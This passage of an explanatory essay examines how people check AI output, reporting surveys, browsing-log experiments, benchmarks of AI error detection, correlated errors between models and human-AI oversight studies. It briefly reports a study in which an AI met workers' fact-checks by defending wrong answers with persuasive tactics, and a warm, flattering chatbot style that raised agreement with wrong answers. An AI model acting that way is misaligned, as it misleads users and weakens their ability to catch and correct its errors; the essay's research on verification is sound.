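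Many of these surveys also come from companies with something to sell. Omni Calculator, which ran the engineering survey, publishes online calculators that compete with chatbots for calculations. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports that UK employees spend almost as long each week checking or redoing AI work as using AI. That survey came from UnlikelyAI, which promotes its system as fully accurate. The numbers may be sound, but a company is more likely to publicise a survey that makes its product look necessary.

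Surveys ask less often whether people use AI to check their own work than whether they check what AI tells them. According to a figure cited by INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, 63% of employees say they mainly use AI to double-check their own work. If that is even roughly right, checking with AI is already common.

### What people did when researchers recorded them

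Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded people's browsing instead of asking them about it. Their 199 usable participants, recruited through an online platform, each answered six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. For every question, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed an answer with working links to its sources. Three of the six answers were right and three were wrong, in random order. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

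The researchers chose questions with a tempting wrong answer. One asked which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many web pages wrongly put the elephants first, as the chatbot did when it answered incorrectly.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page (one that was not a chatbot or an AI summary) on all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one on only some questions. On any one question, about 55% of participants opened an ordinary page. If each person had decided independently on each question, with a 55% chance of opening one, only about six people would have done so on all six questions and about two on none.

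Some of the 63 asked the chatbot a follow-up question or consulted another AI tool. Only 13% of participants consulted no source of any kind during the whole task, counting further messages to the chatbot as a source. About 28% opened no page of any kind.

Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened another source. The researchers had picked errors that looked plausible, and people might well have checked more if the errors had been obvious. Still, the result shows that a plausible error does little to prompt people to check, which is a problem for the many people who told Kelley and Ryser that they check when something looks off. Participants were somewhat more likely to open an ordinary page when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, but they gave that rating after answering, so what they found may have influenced it.

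Trust was the strongest predictor of checking that the researchers measured. People who rated chatbots as more reliable and trustworthy were much less likely to open either ordinary pages or other AI sources. Yazan and colleagues interpret this trust as an existing attitude that shapes behaviour, which is probably partly right. But some of the low trust could be a result of checking, because they asked about trust at the end of the experiment. By then, the people who checked had seen other sources contradict the chatbot, while those who hadn't checked had little reason to think less of it.

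People with high trust were also more likely to send the chatbot further messages. This relies on the chatbot to confirm its own claims, though it may feel like checking. Deloitte describes a study in which AI responded to workers' fact-checks by defending its original answer with a series of persuasive tactics.

### A friendlier chatbot

Half of the experiment tested the effect of the chatbot's manner. Some participants got plain answers, and others got the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. The warm style did not change how much people checked, but it made them more likely to agree with wrong answers, roughly doubling the odds in the researchers' statistical model. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them counted it against the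 chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues stress that friendliness significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and just missed the usual threshold for significance. It seems more likely that friendliness makes people a little more inclined to agree in general, which helps when the chatbot is right and hurts when it is wrong. The effect on wrong answers only narrowly met the threshold, in a study that tested many relationships, so it needs repeating.

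### Which sources did people open?

Participants who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots or Google's AI summaries, answered more questions correctly, but those who opened more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool could be a good strategy. Their data don't establish that, because participants chose their own sources, and those who consulted another AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

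The researchers found that people who generally opened more AI sources were more accurate. But participants were no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI sources than they usually did. If the sources themselves improved accuracy, we would expect some difference there. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of question, or more careful. Participants may also have consulted more sources when a question was harder, which would hide a real benefit. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to sources could distinguish between these explanations.

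Ordinary web pages did poorly for a simpler reason. For the chatbot's wrong answers, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot said Venezuela, and Wikipedia's page on such countries also ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who checked that page would have been reassured that the chatbot was right. Many web pages shared the chatbot's error, so the web was not independent evidence. An employee who compares an AI's revenue figure with the company's accounts has a much better source.

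In this experiment, most people who wanted to check an answer ran their own search. Every answer came with links, but these made up only about 1% of the ordinary pages that participants opened, or roughly 20 pages out of 2,000, across almost 1,200 answers. The low click rate on ChatGPT's references may therefore understate how much its users check. A separate search can help catch errors that came from the chatbot's sources, but only the linked page can show whether the chatbot reported its source correctly.

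The experiment may not give a good estimate of how often people check in ordinary life. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew researchers were recording their browsing. A search button next to every answer also served as a reminder. All this probably encouraged checking. On the other hand, a correct answer earned only 10 pence, and participants who wanted privacy could have searched in another window.

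### Advisers with an organisation behind them

Many people use AI through a chatbot that belongs to an airline, a hospital or their employer. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about its refund policy may feel that she has already asked the authority. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible.

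Blanchard and colleagues looked for evidence on whether people check such advisers less than they check ChatGPT. They found very little, so their review draws mostly on studies of search tools, medical questions and similar tasks. They separate *skepticism*, or recognising that an answer may need checking, from verification and reliance. They also separate trying to verify an answer from succeeding. Of the 18 studies in their table, only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when people in the other studies accepted a wrong answer, we can't tell whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing.

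One of the six, by Liu and colleagues, logged what 77 people did while using a language model to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The researchers had planted plausible misinformation in the model's responses. People who relied on the model too much tended to skip reading the task carefully at the start, copy whole paragraphs and keep going back to the model. Some hesitated over the false information but accepted it.

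Court records also show how people with a professional duty to check behave. A public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. These cases show that people don't always check AI output, even when they risk a judge's sanction. We can't infer much from the total about how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI and checked properly.

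### Why people's accounts differ from their behaviour

Some people surely exaggerate how much they check, because the advice to check AI output is well known and some employers require it. But honest answers could also mislead, because surveys usually count people who check rather than outputs that get checked, and any unchecked output may contain an error. Suppose one worker gets five AI answers a week and checks them all, while another gets 95 and checks five. Both can truthfully say that they check at least sometimes, but together they check only ten answers out of 100.

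Heavy users make up a larger share of AI use than of survey respondents. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often trusted them more, and those who trusted them more checked less. If the same holds at work, the share of AI answers that people check could be a good deal lower than the share of people who say they check.

Memory probably adds to the gap. People are likely to remember an afternoon spent hunting for a reference that didn't exist, but not the forty answers they used without checking. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on conversation showing that people seldom ask themselves whether what they hear is true unless something prompts them. A survey question about checking prompts them to think about accuracy when they aren't trying to finish a task.

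People may also describe their rule for checking more accurately than how often it applies. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 described checking under certain conditions, and only 33 said they always checked. Yet 145 had opened ordinary web pages either on every question or on none. Yazan and colleagues say the accounts fit the behaviour, but many of the people who described selective checking must have done the same thing on all six questions.

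### If checking is a habit

Yazan and colleagues conclude that whether someone checks an answer depends mainly on the person, not the answer. Their statistical model supports this, with very large differences between people and practically none between questions. People also didn't become noticeably more or less likely to open other sources as they worked through the six questions.

But the questions were similar. They were all trivia with the same tiny reward, and participants rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7. Someone who checks whatever she knows little about would have checked all six, while someone who doesn't bother with trivia would have checked none, though he might still check every figure in a tax return. In Lijo's model, too, a person who believes the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time may reasonably leave a series of similar answers unchecked, while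 another who believes it is wrong 30% of the time checks each one. To tell habit from this kind of judgment, researchers would have to watch the same people while changing the stakes or the effort involved. In the maze experiments, such changes did affect how often people accepted wrong answers, so the behaviour can't be pure habit.

To the extent that checking is a habit, making it easier will add fewer new checks than people who argue for it assume. The 82 people who checked on every question can't check more answers, although a better tool would save them time or let them check more thoroughly. The 63 who never opened an ordinary page already had a search one click away. An easier check might persuade those who found even that too much trouble, but not those who saw no need. Most of the increase would have to come from the 54 who checked on only some questions.

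An average checking rate can also obscure who is checking. Suppose ten employees each produce 20 AI-assisted reports a month, one report in 20 contains a serious error, and a check catches 80% of errors. If everyone checks half of their reports, about six errors a month go uncaught, spread evenly among the employees. If five people check everything and the other five check nothing, about six errors still go uncaught, but five of them come from the people who don't check. A manager who knows only the average can't tell these situations apart. Reminding the whole staff to check would help somewhat in the first situation, but in the second, half of the people reminded would already be checking everything.

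Training may help, though perhaps not by making people check more often. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie report that AI literacy and training are associated with more critical use of AI and fewer errors. They also report that less than half of employees have had any training or policy guidance. KPMG's partnership with their university funds Lockey's post. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", were no more likely to open other sources. But they did better when the chatbot was wrong, so they may have been better at judging what they read.

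## How good is AI at finding errors?

People who do check can now hand much of the work to a model. How much they gain depends on the model's *detection rate*, the share of real errors it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct items it flags. Either rate alone can be misleading. For example, a program that flagged every item would have a perfect detection rate.

### A hundred planted errors

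In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers and ran the altered papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, including statistical mistakes and conclusions that went beyond the data. The models caught the first batch too easily, so Litvak wrote subtler ones, often by deleting text. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

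The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set to reason at length, caught 71 of the 100, while the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Refine.ink, which two economics societies are adding to their journals' submission process, caught 57. It cost about $50 a paper, and GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, and newer models may well do better.

All the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times turned up nothing new, so the gain came from using different models. The models' misses were still partly correlated, although Litvak calls the models surprisingly uncorrelated in what they catch. If the misses had been independent, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine.ink and Gemini 3.1 Pro would together have missed about three errors, and all the systems together would have missed almost none instead of seven.

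The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did. To catch an omission, a checker has to know what the paper should contain, because there is no faulty sentence to find.

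The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Another model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only a few of its decisions by hand. Litvak also spread the errors evenly across the categories, but real papers may contain far more of some kinds than others.

### What a false alarm costs

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so about 44 comments per paper matched no planted error. An author who spent five minutes on each would need more than three and a half hours per paper. That time is well spent if most of the comments point to real flaws, but an author who finds that most are wrong may soon stop reading them. Pooling comments from several systems would take even more time, because the eleven systems that Litvak lists made over 3,600 comments between them, though many were presumably duplicates.

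The extra comments may be correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined a similar problem, in which AI judges flagged answers that had avoided a planted false claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 pointed to another real error. Two came from labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. With only 25 cases, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 12%.

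Researchers can count false alarms properly when they know which items are correct. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, such as how long a radiotherapy machine should run to deliver a prescribed dose. Half of the calculations contained one planted error, and the rest were correct. The five strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations.

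This is much better than the scores on the psychology papers, but the task was much narrower. Each calculation had one right answer, and the models received all the inputs, which were correct. Most of the errors were large. A rule that did no calculation and only flagged results outside the usual range caught 37% of them, with 5% false alarms.

When errors are rare, even a 4% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 calculations, of which 10 are wrong. A checker with 99% detection and 4% false alarms, roughly what Claude Opus 5.5 achieved when it saw only the results, would flag about 10 wrong calculations and 40 correct ones, so only one alarm in five would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same detection rate but 11% false alarms, about one in twelve would be real. In Nusrat's test, where half the items were wrong, about 90% of Sonnet's alarms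 were real. Users therefore can't tell how seriously to take an alarm unless they have some idea of how often the work is wrong.

The stronger checker is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a calculation than when it does. Of the roughly 950 calculations it didn't flag, we would expect fewer than one to be wrong, provided that it catches real errors as well as it catches planted ones.

False alarms can also introduce errors into correct work. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw only the results, it raised 16 false alarms, and each came with a "corrected" value that was wrong.

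### Checking facts

Fact-checking is harder to score than arithmetic, because the checker often has to find the evidence and people may disagree about the verdict. AI fact-checking is already very common. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault et al., 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from two AI bots on the social network X, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. These rates suggest that Grok was about as consistent with the professionals as they were with each other, but they don't show how often any of them was right.

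Wack and Warren also examined Grok's answers to users who asked in early 2026 whether a post was true. Only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence, so most answers gave users no source they could check.

Some models wrongly flag many true claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The model correctly classified 92% of the false or mostly false claims, but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. With a different cut-off for calling a claim misleading, the figures were 91% and 66%. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that sound doubtful, so the true ones may have been unusually hard to classify. Still, someone who used this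 model on ordinary news, most of which is true, would get many false alarms.

Other models sometimes give no clear verdict. *LiveFact* (2026) gave leading models false claims along with evidence that contradicted them. The models labeled only 0.2% of these claims real, but they labeled 10.6% ambiguous and gave no answer on 6%. Someone who takes "ambiguous" to mean "probably fine", instead of checking further, would accept about one in ten of these false claims.

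Models do worse when they have to find the evidence themselves. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 public chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time, though the test used only ten claims. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks several chatbots a neutral question just before it publishes each fact-check, so that they can't find its answer online. Some wrongly said that pictures came from Iran or Israel, and that a fake council poster was official. In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, 15 models were tested on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims and did better when given selected evidence.

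AI models still make errors when they have the right document. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested how well seven models judge whether a court decision supports a claim about it. Llama 3.3 70B was right 81% of the time overall but accepted 49% of the claims that the decision never mentioned. GLM-4.7 accepted only 1.2% of claims that the decision contradicted, but 9.6% of those it didn't mention. As with the psychology papers, the models had more trouble detecting missing information than detecting errors. This matters for checking citations, where a common fault is citing a real source that doesn't address the point.

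The explanation that comes with a verdict can also contain errors. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 88% of questions about fresh news correctly. *NewsBench* (2026) checked every factual claim in an answer, and found at least one false claim in 25% of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and in slightly over 40% of those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. These results are compatible because one answer can contain many claims. If an answer makes 15 claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, about 26% of answers will contain an error. Models also make errors when summarising a text they have been given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on this task.

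### How the question changes the verdict

A model may judge the same work differently depending on how the user presents it. Nusrat gave each model the same calculations twice, once with a colleague's full working and once with only the final result. The small open model gpt-oss-20b raised false alarms on 5% of the correct calculations with the working and 39% without it. It also caught more errors without the working (96% instead of 82%), but mainly because it flagged more calculations overall, whether or not they were correct. Results for the five strongest models changed little.

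*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested a smaller change on two open models that were checking whether answers relied on outdated legal clauses. The material given to the models described a clause either as in force or, more cautiously, as having no recorded amendment. With the cautious wording, one model's catch rate rose from 7% to 16% and the other's from 31% to 41%, while false alarms rose slightly. The test covered only nine clauses, too few to show that the wording made the difference. When a record wrongly marked a current clause as replaced, both models objected to correct answers more often than they did with no record. That result rests on only three clauses, but it suggests that a checker may adopt a mistake the user includes in the question.

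People often ask about a claim without asking whether it is true. An analyst who asks a chatbot why exit interviews cut turnover by a quarter assumes that they do. Asking what evidence supports the claim would invite a check. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements into both kinds of question, in several languages and with varying claims of authority, and concluded that models respond to factual errors "ambiguously and ineffectively".

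### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 10% wrong. A user accepts any answer the models agree on. How often will an accepted answer be wrong?

If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong on a question is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With only two possible answers, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is therefore:

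0.01 / 0.82 = 1.2%

Now suppose that the errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors tell us nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that the two are wrong on exactly the same questions. For two models with the same error rate *p* and a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.6, that is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064. The chance that both are right goes up by the same 0.054, from 0.81 to 0.864. They now agree 92.8% of the time, and the share of agreed answers that are wrong is:

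0.064 / 0.928 = 6.9%

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models right | 810 | 864 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 64 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 72 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| First model's 100 errors that the second contradicts | 90 | 36 |

If two models make independent errors, their agreement cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to about 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, agreement cuts it only to about 7%, even though the models agree more often and so look more convincing.

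When the models disagree, one of them must be wrong, and since they are equally accurate, there is a 50% chance that it is the first. This is true in both columns, but correlated models disagree less often. A user who looked up every disputed question in a trustworthy source would therefore remove 90 of the first model's errors in the independent case, but only 36 in the correlated one. Both cases support MIDAS's advice to treat disagreement between models as a reason to investigate.

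Agreement can be stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers. If two models independently give the same page number, it is unlikely that both made it up, because two invented page numbers would rarely match. This reasoning fails if the models tend to pick the same wrong answer.

### How correlated are the errors?

When two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of questions, most of them with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did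 accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but also be less likely to catch each other's remaining ones.

Newer models show the same pattern in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because weaker models that shared a mistake outvoted the best one.

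*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports one of the highest published correlations between models' errors, 0.77 for forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro measured error as the probability a model gave minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without sharing any false belief. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could foresee, so the figure is unsuitable for the calculation above. The right correlation depends on the task, and users will seldom know it. The limited evidence suggests that two models' errors overlap more than a model's and a person's do.

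Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. This problem is most extreme when a model checks its own work.

Nusrat illustrates this with a single mistake. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, so a dose calculation needs a correction when the patient is not at the distance for which the clinic calibrated the machine. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. It then accepted all 20 results in which a fictional colleague had made the same omission, and it rejected 19 of the 20 correct results. It would presumably have approved all of its own errors if asked to review its work.

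Models that could do a calculation themselves didn't always check it well either. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, applied the correction in 17 of 20 calculations of its own but accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that left it out. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it every time and caught the omission in every worksheet, but when it saw only the final results, it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the test shows that such failures happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

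### Fallible evidence or the same problem again?

People who use AI heavily for research disagree about whether asking a model counts as checking. Suppose a writer has learned much of what she knows about a historical period from a chatbot. She asks a model to look for historical mistakes in her draft essay and looks up few of its answers herself. Critics say the problem remains, since the second system has flaws similar to the first and nobody has yet checked a fact. Defenders reply that a model's answer is ordinary evidence, a bit weaker than a colleague's word. They argue that nobody verifies everything a colleague says, and that for many purposes it is enough to know that something is very probably true.

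The calculation above partly supports both positions. The critics would be entirely right only if the errors had a correlation of 1. At 0.6, the second opinion takes a few seconds and still exposes 36 of 100 errors. But the defenders can't assume that agreement is strong evidence that the draft is correct. If the writer's own beliefs came from a chatbot, her draft and the check may share the same mistakes, so we should expect the correlation to be high.

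The critics also object to comparing a model with a colleague, because a colleague is more likely to admit to not knowing. Defenders say that recent models invent much less than earlier ones and usually get the broad outline of a field right even when they get details wrong. If so, a second opinion from a model should be better at catching a misunderstanding of bankruptcy law in an essay than a wrong year for a bankruptcy statute. The defenders' case is also stronger where users quickly discover mistakes. If a chatbot names a camera menu that doesn't exist, the user finds out when she looks at the camera, whereas a wrong date in an essay may never be noticed.

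Some UK business leaders use one AI to check another even though they know AI makes mistakes, according to *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), an article on the technology news site IT Pro. The article draws on a survey by the market research company GWI, in which 81% of leaders used AI every day and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. Just under 40% reported having to redo work, and 35% had received customer complaints.

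The article's headline calls the practice "an accident waiting to happen". These figures show that wrong AI output reaches important decisions, but not that checking with a second AI made those decisions worse. To show that, we would need to compare leaders who cross-checked with similar leaders who didn't, and to know whether the second AI replaced a person's check or was used where there would have been no check.

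The article also describes 26% of leaders as "more than half" when it presumably means more than a quarter. A person or a model can catch this error from the sentence alone, but would need GWI's data to check whether 26% is the right figure.

### Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement

AI can also produce work that a simple, reliable procedure can check. The clearest example is a machine-checked proof, which a mathematician or a model writes in a formal language such as Lean. A program then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects any proof with a wrong step, however convincing the argument sounds, so the check works even when the writer is unreliable.

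In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of the mathematics of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, too long for almost anyone to check in full. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the machine-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The proof-checking program would not accept the proof until the agents had filled the gaps in those arguments, so nobody had to trust an AI's opinion that the gaps existed.

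Other results are hard to find but easy to recompute. Widely used US cryptography standards rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result, as he reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Anyone else can run the same generator from the same starting point and compare its output with the published seeds, and a match would be good evidence even if the model's explanation were muddled.

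Most office work can't be turned into a formal proof, but parts of it can be recomputed or tested. A user can re-add a spreadsheet total or the headcount sum in the turnover memo, and she can run good tests on a code change. In these cases, it is often better to ask a model for a calculation she can run than for its opinion of the answer.

These checks have limits. Recomputing the seeds shows how someone could have produced them and makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, but it doesn't prove that the cryptography is secure. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, if someone accidentally writes a theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, almost any conclusion about them can be proved, because no such numbers exist. A person still has to read the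 definitions and the final statement, though that is far less work than reading the whole proof.

Nusrat ran into this problem while building the medical physics test. Two separately written versions of the answer-producing code agreed almost perfectly on 60,000 items, but both followed the same written specification. Nusrat later read the radiation-shielding report behind some of the questions and found that the specification misstated one of the report's rules. The error had entered the specification while Nusrat was fixing an ambiguity that the second version of the code had exposed.

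## Does AI help make people better at catching AI's mistakes?

A person usually decides what to do with an AI checker's result. We can't predict how many errors the two will catch together from how well each does alone, because the person has often seen the AI's answer before settling on their own. In some experiments, people with AI help gave more right answers overall but noticed fewer of the AI's mistakes.

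For "trust but verify", the drop in noticed mistakes matters more than the rise in right answers, because a person who checks an AI's answer can improve it only if it is wrong.

### Why average accuracy misleads

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early study, asked people to judge true-or-false claims that others had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages per claim, and a third saw ChatGPT's explanation of whether each claim was true. Each group had 16 people, who judged 20 claims each. The version of ChatGPT used, now long out of date, was right about 78% of the claims.

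| What people saw | Right on all claims | Right where ChatGPT was right | Right where ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate on average as people who read the passages, and much faster, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. Out of every 100 claims, they corrected about 8 of ChatGPT's 22 errors and rejected about 10 of its 78 right answers, so their final answers were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's own.

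A short formula shows how the average hides this. Let *a* be the share of questions the AI gets right. Suppose AI help raises people's accuracy by *G* points on those questions and lowers it by *L* points on the rest. Average accuracy then changes by:

*aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*

For the explanations, *G* is 26 and *L* is 14, so the average rises whenever *a* is above 14/40, or 35%. If people reacted to it in the same way, an AI that was wrong on six claims in ten would still have raised the average. An AI that was right 95% of the time would raise the average by 24 points, although people would still correct only 35% of its errors.

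The average is the right measure for someone who just wants as many correct answers as possible, but a poor one for a firm that keeps a person in the process because the AI makes mistakes.

In about 41% of the cases where people overruled a wrong explanation, they had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave people with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

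### Four thousand questions with newer models

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a much larger comparison. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, with three people answering each question in each of three conditions. The questions came from eight sets, most of them related to supervising AI. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two chatbot replies the original user had preferred. Others were factual questions or reasoning puzzles. The researchers looked for sets on which a test model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to improve on the AI.

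In one condition, people worked without help. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The answers came in random order, with no sign of the model's top choice. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

The table shows how accurate people were without and with help, counting the most common answer among the three people as the group's answer. The percentages for questions the model got right are calculated from the study's other figures.

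| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the model got right | Questions the model got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The overall figures barely changed, but people corrected over a third fewer errors when they saw candidate answers. Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. People without help answered about 500 of these correctly, compared with about 280 for people who saw candidate answers. If Sonnet had been right on 90% of the questions and people had reacted the same way, the help would have looked successful because it would have raised average accuracy by about five points.

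The results varied a lot between sets of questions. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. On detailed plans for household robots, people with help recognised more of the safe plans but fewer of the unsafe ones. They recognised 81% of the unsafe plans with candidate answers and 85% with smaller questions, compared with 90% without help.

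### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the help caused these differences. They ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the results can't show whether the difference between the two kinds came from Gemini's method or from Gemini itself.

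The AI helpers had no web search, but on two sets of factual questions, the researchers used separate answers, produced with search, to judge whether "the model" was right. So people didn't always see the mistake that the table counts against the model. On one of these sets, people who saw candidate answers were 26 points less accurate than people without help. Some of those without help may have searched the web, though the researchers don't know how many did. People who saw a list of plausible names from a model's memory may have thought they didn't need to search.

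Some of the models' apparent errors may also be errors in the answer key, since the researchers required only that at least 90% of a set's reference answers be correct. In one debatable case they mention, the robot was supposed to refuse to slice a potato "without guidance". If the key is wrong, a person who correctly agrees with the model is marked as wrong.

These problems make the exact size of the drop uncertain, but they probably don't explain all of it. When the researchers scored people individually and gave all eight sets equal weight, accuracy on the model's errors was still 13 points lower with candidate answers and 11 points lower with smaller questions.

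### Unaided people make different mistakes

Before seeing any AI help, people were a more useful second opinion for a model than another model was. They were slightly less accurate than either Sonnet or Gemini, but their errors overlapped less with a model's. The correlation between their errors and a model's was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60.

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. At least one of Sonnet and the group of unaided people was right on 78%, so someone who always knew which to believe could have gained almost 13 points. Nobody knows that in advance, so Shi and colleagues tried to choose automatically, mainly by comparing how confident the person and the model were. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results,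 the choices were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

Confidence seems a weak guide to whether an answer is right, because both people and models are often sure of wrong answers. AI help can make this worse. People who worked through Gemini's smaller questions reported higher confidence, so the automatic rule chose their answers more often, even though they corrected fewer of Gemini's errors.

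### How people came to agree with wrong answers

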